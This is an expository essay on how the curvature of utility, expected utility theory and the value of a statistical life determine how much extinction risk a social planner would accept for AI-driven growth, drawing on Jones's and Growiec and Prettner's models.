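# Curvature of Utility and the Diminishing Value of Extra Consumption in AI Risk Decisions

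## The gamble and the utility curve

The curvature of utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. An extra $1,000 a year makes more difference to someone who lives on $20,000 than to someone who lives on $200,000, and curvature quantifies how much more. Economists have long used it to study taxes, insurance, saving and share prices. More recently, a few have used it to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence might bring.

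Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI able to do every economically valuable task would let growth rise from about 1.75 percent a year to between 20 and 30 percent, because an economy can keep adding computers and robots per person but not human brains. Consumption doubles in about 40 years at the old rate and in under three at 30 percent. The same systems might also take over the important decisions and cause human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that the wealth and the danger are hard to separate, since an AI strong enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten everyone's life.

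In the simplified choice, society can either decline the AI and keep consuming what it does today, or accept it. If it accepts, everyone dies with probability p, and with probability 1 − p everyone survives and becomes much richer. Actual policy has more options, but Jones leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting. He says his calculations apply at the point where further delay would no longer reduce p.

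In *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones concluded that how much extinction risk a decision-maker should accept in return for growth depends on the curvature of utility. A decision-maker with log utility, for whom every doubling of consumption is worth the same, accepts large risks. One with a curvature of 2 or more accepts very little risk. Both kinds of utility are ordinary choices in macroeconomics, so an assumption that economists usually make without comment could determine whether risking everyone's life looks reasonable.

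### The acceptance rule

The calculation uses expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how good a situation is for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Under the theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility. People's actual choices often break this rule, but work on the AI gamble uses it as advice. Economists imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who maximises everyone's expected welfare, and ask what that planner ought to do.

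In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli described a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average the buyer gains 1,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought it sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket and for a pauper to refuse, because each ducat adds more to the pauper's utility. Under log utility, the purchase makes sense for anyone who owns at least 49,500 ducats.

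For the AI gamble, let u(today) be the utility of living at today's consumption and u(rich) the utility of living after the AI has made people rich, and let being dead count as zero. Accepting then has an expected utility of (1 − p)·u(rich) + p·0. Declining has u(today). The planner accepts when

(1 − p) · u(rich) ≥ u(today).

Solving for p gives the tolerable risk, the highest probability of extinction at which the planner still accepts:

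p* = 1 − u(today) / u(rich).

If greater wealth would raise utility from 4 to 5, the planner would accept a risk of extinction of up to 20 percent. The planner would accept a 50 percent risk only if utility at least doubled, which usually takes far more than a doubling of consumption.

Jones had used the same rule ten years earlier in *Life and Growth* (2013), which did not involve AI. In that model, each generation decides whether to do research, which nearly always raises its consumption but very occasionally kills that generation. Jones called this Russian roulette. If curvature is below 1 and growth is large enough relative to the danger, generations keep doing research forever. If curvature is 1 or above, they grow richer until one of them has too much to lose and stops.

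The rule does not depend on the size of the population or the rate at which the planner discounts the future. In Jones's simplest version, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. The number of people and the length of the future therefore multiply both sides of the inequality equally and cancel. This simplification also means that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts exactly as much as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones concedes that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than the rule allows.

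### Marginal utility and γ

How far u(rich) lies above u(today) depends on the shape of the curve that turns consumption into utility. The slope of the curve at any point is marginal utility, the utility that one more unit of consumption adds. Curvature, written γ (gamma), is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. In symbols, following Chetty (2003), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*,

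γ = −c · u″(c) / u′(c),

where c is consumption, u′ is marginal utility and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes.

Doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to one half of its previous level if γ = 1, one quarter if γ = 2 and one eighth if γ = 3. For people ten times as rich as today, an extra dollar is worth a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of what it is worth now, for the same values of γ.

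These figures assume that γ stays the same at every level of consumption. The utility functions with that property form the CRRA family (for constant relative risk aversion), and both Jones and Growiec and Prettner use them. Marginal utility in this family is c^(−γ), and adding up marginal utility along the curve gives the formula for utility itself:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1,

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

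The first line would divide by zero at γ = 1, so the natural logarithm replaces it. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69, and utility grows without limit. At γ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and utility stays below ū however rich people become.

### One number, three jobs

A person who faces even odds of living on $40,000 or $80,000 a year can expect $60,000 on average, but at γ = 2 a sure $53,300 is just as good. The shortfall reflects aversion to risk. If the same person instead has $40,000 a year in the first half of life and $80,000 in the second, a steady $53,300 is again just as good, leaving impatience aside. Here γ measures reluctance to shift consumption over time, and economists often quote its inverse, 1/γ, as the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.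 If half of a population lives on $40,000 and the other half on $80,000, a planner who adds up everyone's utility would prefer a society in which everybody had $53,400. In this case γ measures aversion to inequality. In all three cases, the break-even figure is about $56,600 at γ = 1 and about $50,600 at γ = 3.

The answers coincide because the formula averages utility in the same way over chances, over years and over people. A real person's attitudes to the three need not match. Someone can hate gambling but not mind consuming little when young, or take big risks with their savings but still want large transfers to the poor. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people on their attitudes to risk, to inequality between people and to inequality over time, and found the three only weakly correlated. Barsky and colleagues (1997), in *Preference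 Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, found that tolerance of risk and willingness to move consumption between years were essentially uncorrelated across individuals. Noise in survey answers pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlations may be somewhat stronger, but neither result supports treating the three attitudes as one.

The AI gamble mainly involves risk, but it also involves time, because growth takes years to arrive, and inequality, if most of the riches go to a few people. Using a γ estimated from saving data in the acceptance rule assumes that people's preference for steady consumption also determines humanity's willingness to risk extinction. Growiec and Prettner make this assumption, but they say that it is far from obvious, that only a few earlier papers have done the same, and that readers should treat the results with caution.

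### Why extinction is not like losing money

Whether a gamble over money is worth taking depends on the shape of the utility curve but not on its level. Suppose an investment doubles the investor's consumption if it succeeds and halves it if it fails. Under CRRA utility, the investor accepts up to a 1/2 chance of failure at γ = 1, 1/3 at γ = 2 and 1/5 at γ = 3. The constant ū adds the same amount to the utility of every outcome, so it doesn't affect these limits.

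If the gamble risks death instead of the halving, ū no longer cancels, because the dead get zero utility, and all of u(today) is at stake. Hall and Jones (2007) ran into this in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, when they asked why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. They note that most of applied economics needs only marginal utility, and that adding a constant to utility doesn't change what people choose. But what someone would pay for an extra year of life depends on the level of utility, so the constant matters a great deal. They credit the point to the economist Sherwin Rosen.

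Death can be given a utility of zero because adding the same amount to every outcome, death included, never changes which act has the highest expected utility. But the gap in utility between being alive and being dead does matter. With γ above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative, so without a positive ū the formula would rank every life below death. At γ = 2, today's utility would then be −1 and the utility of doubled consumption −0.5, and a planner who followed the acceptance rule would accept the gamble even if extinction were certain.

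Even with ū added, utility still turns negative at very low consumption. In *Life and Growth*, Jones set this problem aside, arguing that the level at which it happens is very low for plausible values. But in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses ū = 7 at γ = 2, so utility is negative below one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. A large part of the world lives on less than that. The formula fits rich countries but is no guide to whether poor people's lives are worth living.

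The curvature of utility and its level today together determine the tolerable risk. In the table below, today's consumption is 1 and u(today) is either 2 or 10, on a scale where one percent more consumption adds about 0.01 to utility at every γ. The percentages follow from the acceptance rule.

| γ | Consumption doubles, u(today) = 2 | Consumption doubles, u(today) = 10 | Consumption rises 100-fold, u(today) = 2 | Consumption rises 100-fold, u(today) = 10 |
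|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 4.8% | 33.1% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 3.6% | 20.0% | 4.8% |

When consumption only doubles, the height of utility, u(today), affects the tolerable risk more than its curvature, γ. Raising u(today) from 2 to 10 cuts the tolerable risk by about three quarters, while raising γ from 1 to 3 cuts it by less than half. Curvature matters more when the gain is enormous. Jones's contrast is then clear if u(today) is 10, since a planner with log utility accepts a risk of 31.5 percent and one with γ = 2 accepts only 9 percent. But a planner with γ = 2 and a u(today) of only 2 accepts 33 percent, slightly more than the log-utility planner at 10. Jones's claim therefore depends on the height as well as on γ. He derives the height from what Americans pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility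 to zero at subsistence, so in their calculations the height depends on the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence.

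## Why utility has a ceiling when curvature exceeds one

For a given level of utility today, γ alone determines how much a rise in consumption can add to it. Jones sets this level at 6, which means that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The most extreme promise about AI is that it will make consumption infinite. Under the acceptance rule, that would be worth any risk short of certain extinction if γ is 1 or less, but a risk of at most one in seven if γ is 2.

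### Adding up marginal utility

Set today's consumption to 1. Marginal utility, c^(−γ), is then also 1 today, so a gain of 0.5 in utility is worth half a year's consumption at today's marginal value. To find what a society gains when its consumption rises from 1 to some higher level X, add up the marginal utility of every unit in between:

gain = ∫₁^X c^(−γ) dc = (1 − X^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1) when γ is not 1,

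gain = log X when γ = 1.

If γ is above 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so X^(1−γ) shrinks toward zero as X grows, and the gain approaches but never exceeds 1/(γ − 1). If γ is below 1, the exponent is positive and the gain grows without limit. If γ equals 1, the gain is logarithmic and also grows without limit, though slowly.

Each doubling of consumption covers twice as many units as the one before, but each unit adds only 2^(−γ) times as much utility, so the doubling adds 2^(1−γ) times as much in total. At γ = 1.5 each doubling adds about 71 percent as much as the previous one, at γ = 2 half as much, and at γ = 3 a quarter. Gains that shrink by a constant proportion have a finite sum, so utility has a ceiling whenever γ exceeds 1. At γ = 1 every doubling adds the same amount, and at γ = 0.5 each adds 41 percent more than the last, so in both cases utility grows without limit.

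Marginal utility falls towards zero at every positive γ, including under log utility, which has no ceiling, so diminishing returns alone do not produce one. Under log utility, someone a thousand times richer than today gets a thousandth as much from an extra dollar, but doubling their consumption takes a thousand times as many dollars, so it adds as much utility as doubling it today. Utility has a ceiling only if marginal utility falls proportionally faster than consumption rises.

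The ceiling is today's utility of 6 plus the largest possible gain, which makes it 8 at γ = 1.5, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. At γ = 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the utility that unlimited consumption could provide, so growth can add only the remaining seventh. Half of the possible gain arrives when consumption has multiplied by 2^(1/(γ−1)), which is 4 at γ = 1.5, 2 at γ = 2 and about 1.4 at γ = 3. Nine tenths arrives at 100, 10 and about 3 times today's consumption, respectively.

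### How much risk the gain can justify

With u(today) = 6 and u(rich) = 6 + gain, the formula for the tolerable risk becomes

p* = gain / (6 + gain).

Putting in the largest possible gain, 1/(γ − 1), gives the tolerable risk for infinite riches:

p* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) · 6).

The table works out both formulas for a one-off gamble, in which a society that declines stays at today's consumption forever.

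| γ | Utility ceiling | Consumption doubles | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.4% | 27.7% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 8.9% | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 7 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

Curvature matters only modestly if AI doubles consumption. A planner with log utility then accepts a little less than twice as much risk as a planner with γ = 3, so two people who disagreed about γ could still agree that a 3 percent risk was worth taking and a 15 percent risk was not. If consumption rises tenfold, the log-utility planner accepts between three and four times as much risk as the other, and if consumption becomes infinite, thirteen times as much. The gap widens because marginal utility falls faster with γ = 3 than with log utility as people get richer.

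When γ is 2 or more, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies nearly as much risk as an infinite one. Consumption that grows at 10 percent a year rises tenfold in about 24 years, so a planner with γ this high has little reason to care whether AI brings very fast growth or something closer to a singularity. The infinite case is useful because it caps the risk that growth can justify, even though, as Growiec and Prettner point out, output cannot physically become infinite in finite time. At γ = 2, the cap is 14.3 percent in the one-off gamble, however much consumption grows.

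Log utility has no such ceiling, so the acceptable risk depends on exactly how rich AI would make people, and nobody can say which forecast is right. A planner with log utility accepts a risk of 43 percent for a hundredfold rise in consumption, 54 percent for a thousandfold rise and 70 percent for a millionfold rise.

Growiec and Prettner's ceiling is also 1/(γ − 1), but their scale starts at subsistence, so the tolerable risk for infinite consumption is C^(1−γ), where C is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Richer societies would therefore accept less risk. At γ = 2, a society living at seven times subsistence would accept a risk of one in seven, which matches the table, and a society at twenty times subsistence would accept one in twenty.

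### Why γ = 1 is a dividing line only for unlimited consumption

For any finite gain in consumption, the tolerable risk changes smoothly as γ passes 1, despite the jump in the last column of the table from 100 percent at γ = 1 to 25 percent at γ = 1.5. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the tolerable risk is 28.0 percent at γ = 0.99, 27.7 percent at γ = 1 and 27.5 percent at γ = 1.01. No survey or experiment could distinguish those three values of γ, and the difference would not affect any decision about a tenfold gain.

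Even for a singularity, where consumption becomes infinite, the tolerable risk falls gradually as γ rises above 1. At γ = 1.01, utility has a ceiling of 106, against 6 today, and the tolerable risk is 94.3 percent. This ceiling also barely affects the gains an actual economy could produce. Consumption would have to multiply by 2^100, more than a million trillion trillion, to achieve half of the possible increase in utility. At γ = 1.1, the ceiling falls to 16 and the tolerable risk to 62.5 percent, but half of the gain still requires people to be about a thousand times as rich as they are now.

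So a planner can believe that utility is bounded and still accept very large risks. The planner becomes cautious only when the ceiling is close to today's utility, which requires γ to be well above 1. At a γ of 1.5, between Jones's two main cases, the planner would still accept a one-in-four risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption if the alternative were no growth.

### Growth without AI

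Economies also grow without transformative AI. American consumption per person has risen by roughly 2 percent a year for a century and a half, enough to double every 35 years. A society that declines the gamble therefore still approaches the utility ceiling, but more slowly, and a singularity adds only the utility that ordinary growth would not yet have delivered.

When γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so the gap is 1. Each doubling of consumption halves the gap, so with 2 percent growth it falls to 0.5 after 35 years and 0.25 after 70. A singularity would close the gap at once, so its benefit in any later year is the gap that would otherwise have remained. If the planner discounts later years at 2 percent, the average gap over the whole future is 0.5. The tolerable risk is that average divided by the ceiling, 0.5/7, or 7.1 percent, which is half the 14.3 percent it would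 be without growth.

Jones's equation for the singularity cutoff does the same calculation for any γ above 1. Written with v for the value of a year of life, g for the growth rate without AI and r for the rate at which the planner discounts the future, less population growth, it is

p* = [1 / (1 + (γ − 1) · v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ − 1) · g / r)].

The left-hand bracket is the one-off gamble from the table, and the right-hand bracket is the correction for ordinary growth. Jones's calibration sets v = 6 and both g and r to 2 percent, so the correction multiplies the tolerable risk by 1/2 at γ = 2 and by 1/3 at γ = 3. At γ = 3, the tolerable risk falls from 7.7 percent to 2.6 percent. At γ = 1.5 it falls from 25 percent to 16.7 percent. At γ = 1.01 it falls only from 94.3 percent to 93.4 percent, because the ceiling is so high that 2 percent growth barely brings utility closer to it. Ordinary growth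 therefore reduces the tolerable risk most, proportionally, at high curvature, where it was already low.

The discount rate, r, cancels out of the one-off gamble but matters here. A singularity's advantage over ordinary growth comes mostly in the next few generations, whereas extinction also forfeits every later one. A planner who cares more about the distant future therefore gives more weight to what extinction would destroy and less to the head start. At γ = 2, lowering r from 2 percent to 1 percent reduces the tolerable risk from 7.1 percent to 4.8 percent, and lowering r to 0.5 percent reduces it to 2.9 percent. The tolerable risk approaches zero as r does, so a planner with γ above 1 who hardly discounts the future would refuse almost any chance of extinction, even for infinite consumption, unless AI also brought something besides consumption, such as longer lives.

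A singularity is also the scenario most favourable to AI. If AI instead raised growth to 10 percent a year, people would have to wait for the gains, and Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 would be 4.9 percent.

Ordinary growth also weakens the case for AI when society can switch it off. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends Jones's model, has a planner choose how many years to run a dangerous AI before shutting it down. Growth stops at the shutdown in Jones's simple version, but Houlden lets it continue at 2 percent a year. In the calibration where this mattered most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer switched the AI on. The effect was smaller when the AI brought very fast growth, because people were so rich by the time of the shutdown that another 2 percent a year added little to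 their utility.

### Does the infinite case refute log utility?

Under log utility, a planner offered infinite consumption should accept a 99.9 percent chance that everyone dies. Ordinary growth does not change this, since any finite future is worth nothing compared with an infinite one. Jones writes that this result "strikes me as unappealing" and adds that this fits a large economic literature that favours γ above 1. Many readers will go further and conclude that log utility must be wrong.

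An older version of the argument concerns the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The average prize is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Log utility resolves this puzzle because it makes the game's expected utility finite. But *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the puzzle returns if the prizes grow faster. If the prize is $100 for one toss and is squared with each further toss, to $10,000 and then $100 million, the expected utility is infinite again, and a gambler with log utility would give up any fortune for a ticket. For any utility function without a ceiling, there are prizes that make the expected utility infinite.

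One reply is that no one can pay such prizes. The fourth prize is already $10 quadrillion. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (Levy, 2024) uses an estimate of total world wealth that is about a tenth of that. The singularity is just as unattainable. A planner with log utility is less reckless when the gains are achievable, and would accept a 90 percent risk of extinction only if consumption rose by a factor of about 3 × 10^23.

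This reply is only partly successful, because the same planner accepts a 50 percent risk of extinction in return for a roughly 400-fold rise in consumption, which breaks no law of physics. For the average American, that rise would mean about $16 million a year. At the growth rates of 20 to 30 percent that Growiec and Prettner consider, it would take 23 to 33 years. Many people will find this trade nearly as bad as the infinite case, even if everyone became that rich.

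If repugnant implications count as evidence, though, they also count against high curvature. Levy applies the same kind of test to personal wealth, but limits the prizes to wealth that exists. He calculates that a person with γ below 0.75 would turn down a certain $10 million for a 1 percent chance of owning all the wealth in the world and a 99 percent chance of owning one dollar. A person with γ above 1.15 would rather own one dollar for certain than take an even chance of owning one cent or all the wealth in the world. Levy thinks that almost nobody would make either choice and concludes that γ must be close to 1.

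Levy's upper limit is weak evidence about AI. At γ = 2, going from one dollar to unlimited wealth adds 1 to utility (with marginal utility set to 1 at one dollar), while going from one dollar to one cent subtracts 99. The person refuses because the curve is so steep below one dollar, but the AI gamble involves consumption at today's level and above. Log utility also gives an implausible answer in a variant of Levy's test. By his equation, a person with log utility would rather have $1.42 for certain than a 1 percent chance of all the world's wealth with one dollar as the consolation. Few people would pass up that chance for an extra 42 cents. One can reject any value of γ by intuition if the stakes are extreme enough.

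Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why the problem is so general. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one worth a hundred years with the probability cut by another 0.1 percent, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that the person should make every swap. A theory that implies stopping somewhere is timid, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and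 B is better than C, then A is better than C. For someone who maximises expected value, unbounded value means recklessness and bounded value means timidity, so choosing a curve with a ceiling avoids the awkward implications of recklessness but accepts those of timidity.

Timidity is more awkward for some goods than for others. At γ = 2, a society a hundred times as rich as today's would have a utility of 6.99 out of a possible 7, and it would refuse a 0.2 percent risk of extinction in return for any further wealth. That seems sensible. Beckstead and Thomas are more troubled by ceilings on other things, such as the number of happy years a person lives. Jones's model puts no ceiling on those, because it limits only the utility of one person in one year and then adds up over people and years. Timidity about consumption is therefore less of a problem than their general argument might suggest,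 which counts in favour of a ceiling.

Rejecting log utility as reckless does not settle how high the ceiling should be. A planner with γ = 1.01 has bounded utility but still accepts a 93 percent risk of extinction for a singularity, so the same objection rules out many bounded curves too, and it rests on a feeling about how much risk is too much. That feeling may not be about consumption. People who recoil from a 99.9 percent risk of extinction may think that the end of humanity is worse than the sum of individual deaths, or that a year of life is worth far more than six years of consumption. Or they may reject expected utility as a guide to such gambles. Beckstead and Thomas discuss other ways to avoid recklessness, such as adding risk aversion beyond what the utility curve implies or ignoring very small probabilities. Each of these would make the planner more cautious in at least some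 gambles without changing γ.

Growiec and Prettner also prefer γ above 1, mainly because most estimates from individual behaviour lie there. They still include the unbounded cases in their calculations because the decision may fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take risks. A low γ then describes how these people might choose, regardless of what a benevolent planner would want.

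Jones's discomfort is good evidence that log utility should not extend to infinity, but it does not measure γ at the incomes people have now or might have after a tenfold rise. Marginal utility could be inversely proportional to consumption up to $1 million a year and fall much faster after that. Utility would then have a ceiling, which would avoid the absurd result at infinite consumption. For a tenfold rise from today's $40,000, the answer would still be the log-utility one of 27.7 percent, more than twice the answer at γ = 2.

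## How much being alive is worth compared with being richer

These results depend heavily on Jones's value of 6 for a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the value were 3, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption, but if it were 12, the planner would accept less than 8 percent. Jones takes the figure of 6 from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of dying. Those payments also offer a check on γ, because the theory predicts how fast they should rise with income.

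### How economists price a small risk of death

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It is the rate at which people would trade money for small changes in their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which uses this example to explain the term, adds that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

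Most American estimates come from wages. If loggers earn $1,000 a year more than otherwise similar workers, and run an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying on the job each year, their pay implies a VSL of $10 million. Researchers compare pay and death rates across many jobs while trying to hold education, experience and other influences on pay constant. They also look at what people spend on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, although a purchase shows only that the buyer values the extra safety at its price or more. Or they ask people directly, which lets them study any risk they like but relies on answers about money that nobody actually hands over. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European agencies on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

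The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) starts from a midpoint of $9.0 million and a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million, in 2013 dollars, according to its *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a central figure of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Adjusted for inflation alone, the HHS midpoint and the EPA figure are both about $12 million at 2025 prices.

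In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The agency said its past estimates of the benefits were too uncertain. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the agency would still consider the effects on health.

Some critics reject the wage evidence altogether. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, follows the economist Peter Dorman in arguing that there is no evidence that workers demand more pay for deadlier jobs. Much dangerous work is badly paid, and people with few alternatives take it. To find a premium, a researcher has to estimate what a logger would earn if logging were safe, and the estimate depends on which other differences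 between jobs the researcher controls for. If Dorman is right, the VSL has to be estimated from surveys and purchases instead. EPA (2024) also acknowledges that the studies behind its own figure are old and may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk.

### From $10 million to six years of consumption

Jones considers a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left to live. Dividing a VSL of $10 million by 40 gives $250,000 for each year. He puts consumption per person at around $40,000 a year, so the ratio v is about six, meaning a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

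More recent figures change the result little. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts 2023 consumption per person at $56,000. The Department of Transportation's VSL for that year is $13.2 million, which gives a v of 5.9. With the round $10 million that Jones still uses, v would be 4.5.

The division by 40 matters more. It treats a year of life four decades from now as worth as much today as the coming year. If people discount later years at 3 percent, 40 years count as only 23, so the same $10 million implies about $433,000 a year and a v of nearly 11. If every year had equal value, a ten-year-old with 70 years ahead would also have a VSL 75 percent higher than the 40-year-old's, but agencies mostly use one figure for all ages. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but it dropped the practice in a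 February 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026).

To connect v with the utility curve, suppose a person has a small probability ε of losing a year of life and would pay at most w to remove the risk. The payment costs u′(c)·w in utility and the risk costs ε·u(c). At the break-even point the two are equal, so w/ε, the dollar value of the year, is u(c)/u′(c). Dividing by consumption gives

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

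If utility were proportional to consumption, v would be exactly 1, and a year of life would be worth a year's spending. Curvature makes v larger, because the first few thousand dollars a year buy food and shelter and add far more utility than the last few thousand. The numerator of v counts the utility each dollar actually adds, while the denominator counts every dollar as if it added only as much as the last one. Jones compares the difference to consumer surplus, the amount by which a purchase is worth more to the buyer than its price.

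For CRRA utility, the definition becomes

v(c) = ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is not 1,

v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

If today's consumption is set to 1 and v to 6, ū must be 6 under log utility and 6 + 1/(γ−1) otherwise. The VSL therefore determines ū, a constant that most of economics can ignore. When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility.

The economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out that v should never be less than 1, because living through a year includes having that year's consumption, so the year must be worth at least as much as the consumption. At γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a v below 1 for people who consume less than two sevenths of the American average, or about $11,400 a year. The formula makes life worse than death only below half that level, so it also undervalues life for many people whose lives it counts as better than death.

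In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988), Rosen derived the price people put on survival from the same utility function that governs their consumption. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel applied the method to medical progress in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), estimating that the gains in life expectancy since 1900 were worth more than $1.2 million to the average American in 2000. In Hall and Jones's model, extra consumption quickly loses its value as incomes grow but an extra year of life does not, so people spend a growing share of their income on health, probably more than 30 percent by the middle of this century. Jones's work on AI uses the same approach, with extinction rather than disease as the risk.

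### If a year of life is worth three years of consumption, or twelve

The low and high HHS figures, adjusted for inflation and compared with consumption in 2023, put v at about 2.5 and 8, a range wide enough to matter. Discounting future years would raise both values. The table shows the tolerable risk in the one-off gamble, gain/(v + gain), for half and double Jones's value.

| γ | Tenfold rise, v = 3 | Tenfold rise, v = 6 | Tenfold rise, v = 12 | Infinite, v = 3 | Infinite, v = 6 | Infinite, v = 12 |
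|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4% | 27.7% | 16.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 31.3% | 18.6% | 10.2% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 7.6% | 4.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

Doubling v cuts the tolerable risk by somewhat less than half, except with log utility and infinite consumption, where no finite value of life changes the tolerable risk. For a tenfold rise in consumption, a planner with log utility and a v of 12 is more cautious than one with γ = 2 and a v of 3. Two people could therefore agree about γ and still disagree about the gamble because only one of them trusts the wage studies.

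Medical practice points to a much lower v. American analysts often judge treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley think this threshold has no particular moral significance, and note that updating it for inflation and growth since 1995 would raise it above $100,000. Even at $100,000, v is only about 1.8, and a planner with that v and γ = 2 would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption. The threshold is partly a rule for dividing a limited health budget, so it is weaker evidence than the VSL of what people would pay to live.

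### Does the value of life rise with income as fast as γ implies?

The same formula predicts how the VSL should differ between rich and poor. The dollar value of a year is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the value of the year rises by

γ + 1/v percent.

Economists call this percentage the income elasticity of the VSL. With v = 6, it should be about 1.2 under log utility, 2.2 at γ = 2 and 3.2 at γ = 3. As people get richer, v rises and 1/v shrinks, so the VSL comes to grow roughly as income to the power γ.

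The predictions differ enough to test. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of a year of their life should rise 2.2-fold under log utility, 4.3-fold at γ = 2 and 8.5-fold at γ = 3. In a society ten times as rich as today's, the value of a statistical life would rise from $10 million to about $138 million under log utility and more than $1.1 billion at γ = 2. This faster rise in the value of life is also why planners with high γ become so cautious after a little growth.

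Louis Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, pointed out that estimates of γ conflicted with estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL. Under ordinary assumptions, the elasticity should be at least as large as γ. Yet researchers studying financial choices often reported a γ of 2 or more, while those studying the VSL reported elasticities of around 0.5. An elasticity below 1 is especially hard to reconcile with Jones's model, because it means that v falls as people get richer, whereas his v rises with consumption whenever γ is 1 or more.

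Later estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life range from 0.5 to 3. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled estimates from wage studies in many countries and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2010), in *Policy relevant heterogeneity in the value of statistical life*, followed American workers over several years and found an average of 1.44, with 2.24 among the lowest paid and 1.23 among the highest. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, compared wage premiums across four decades of American growth and found 1.5 to 1.7. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000), in *Survival is a Luxury Good*, found 2 to 3 in Taiwan during a period of very fast growth.

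Subtracting 1/v from each elasticity gives the implied γ. The table shows these values for v = 6, along with the result of applying the acceptance rule with each γ to a tenfold rise in consumption.

| Evidence | Income elasticity of VSL | Implied γ | Tolerable risk for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 41–48% |
| Viscusi and Masterman, other countries | about 1 | about 0.8 | about 32% |
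| Kniesner and colleagues, average | 1.44 | 1.3 | 22% |
| Costa and Kahn | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 | 18–21% |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan | 2–3 | 1.8–2.8 | 8–15% |

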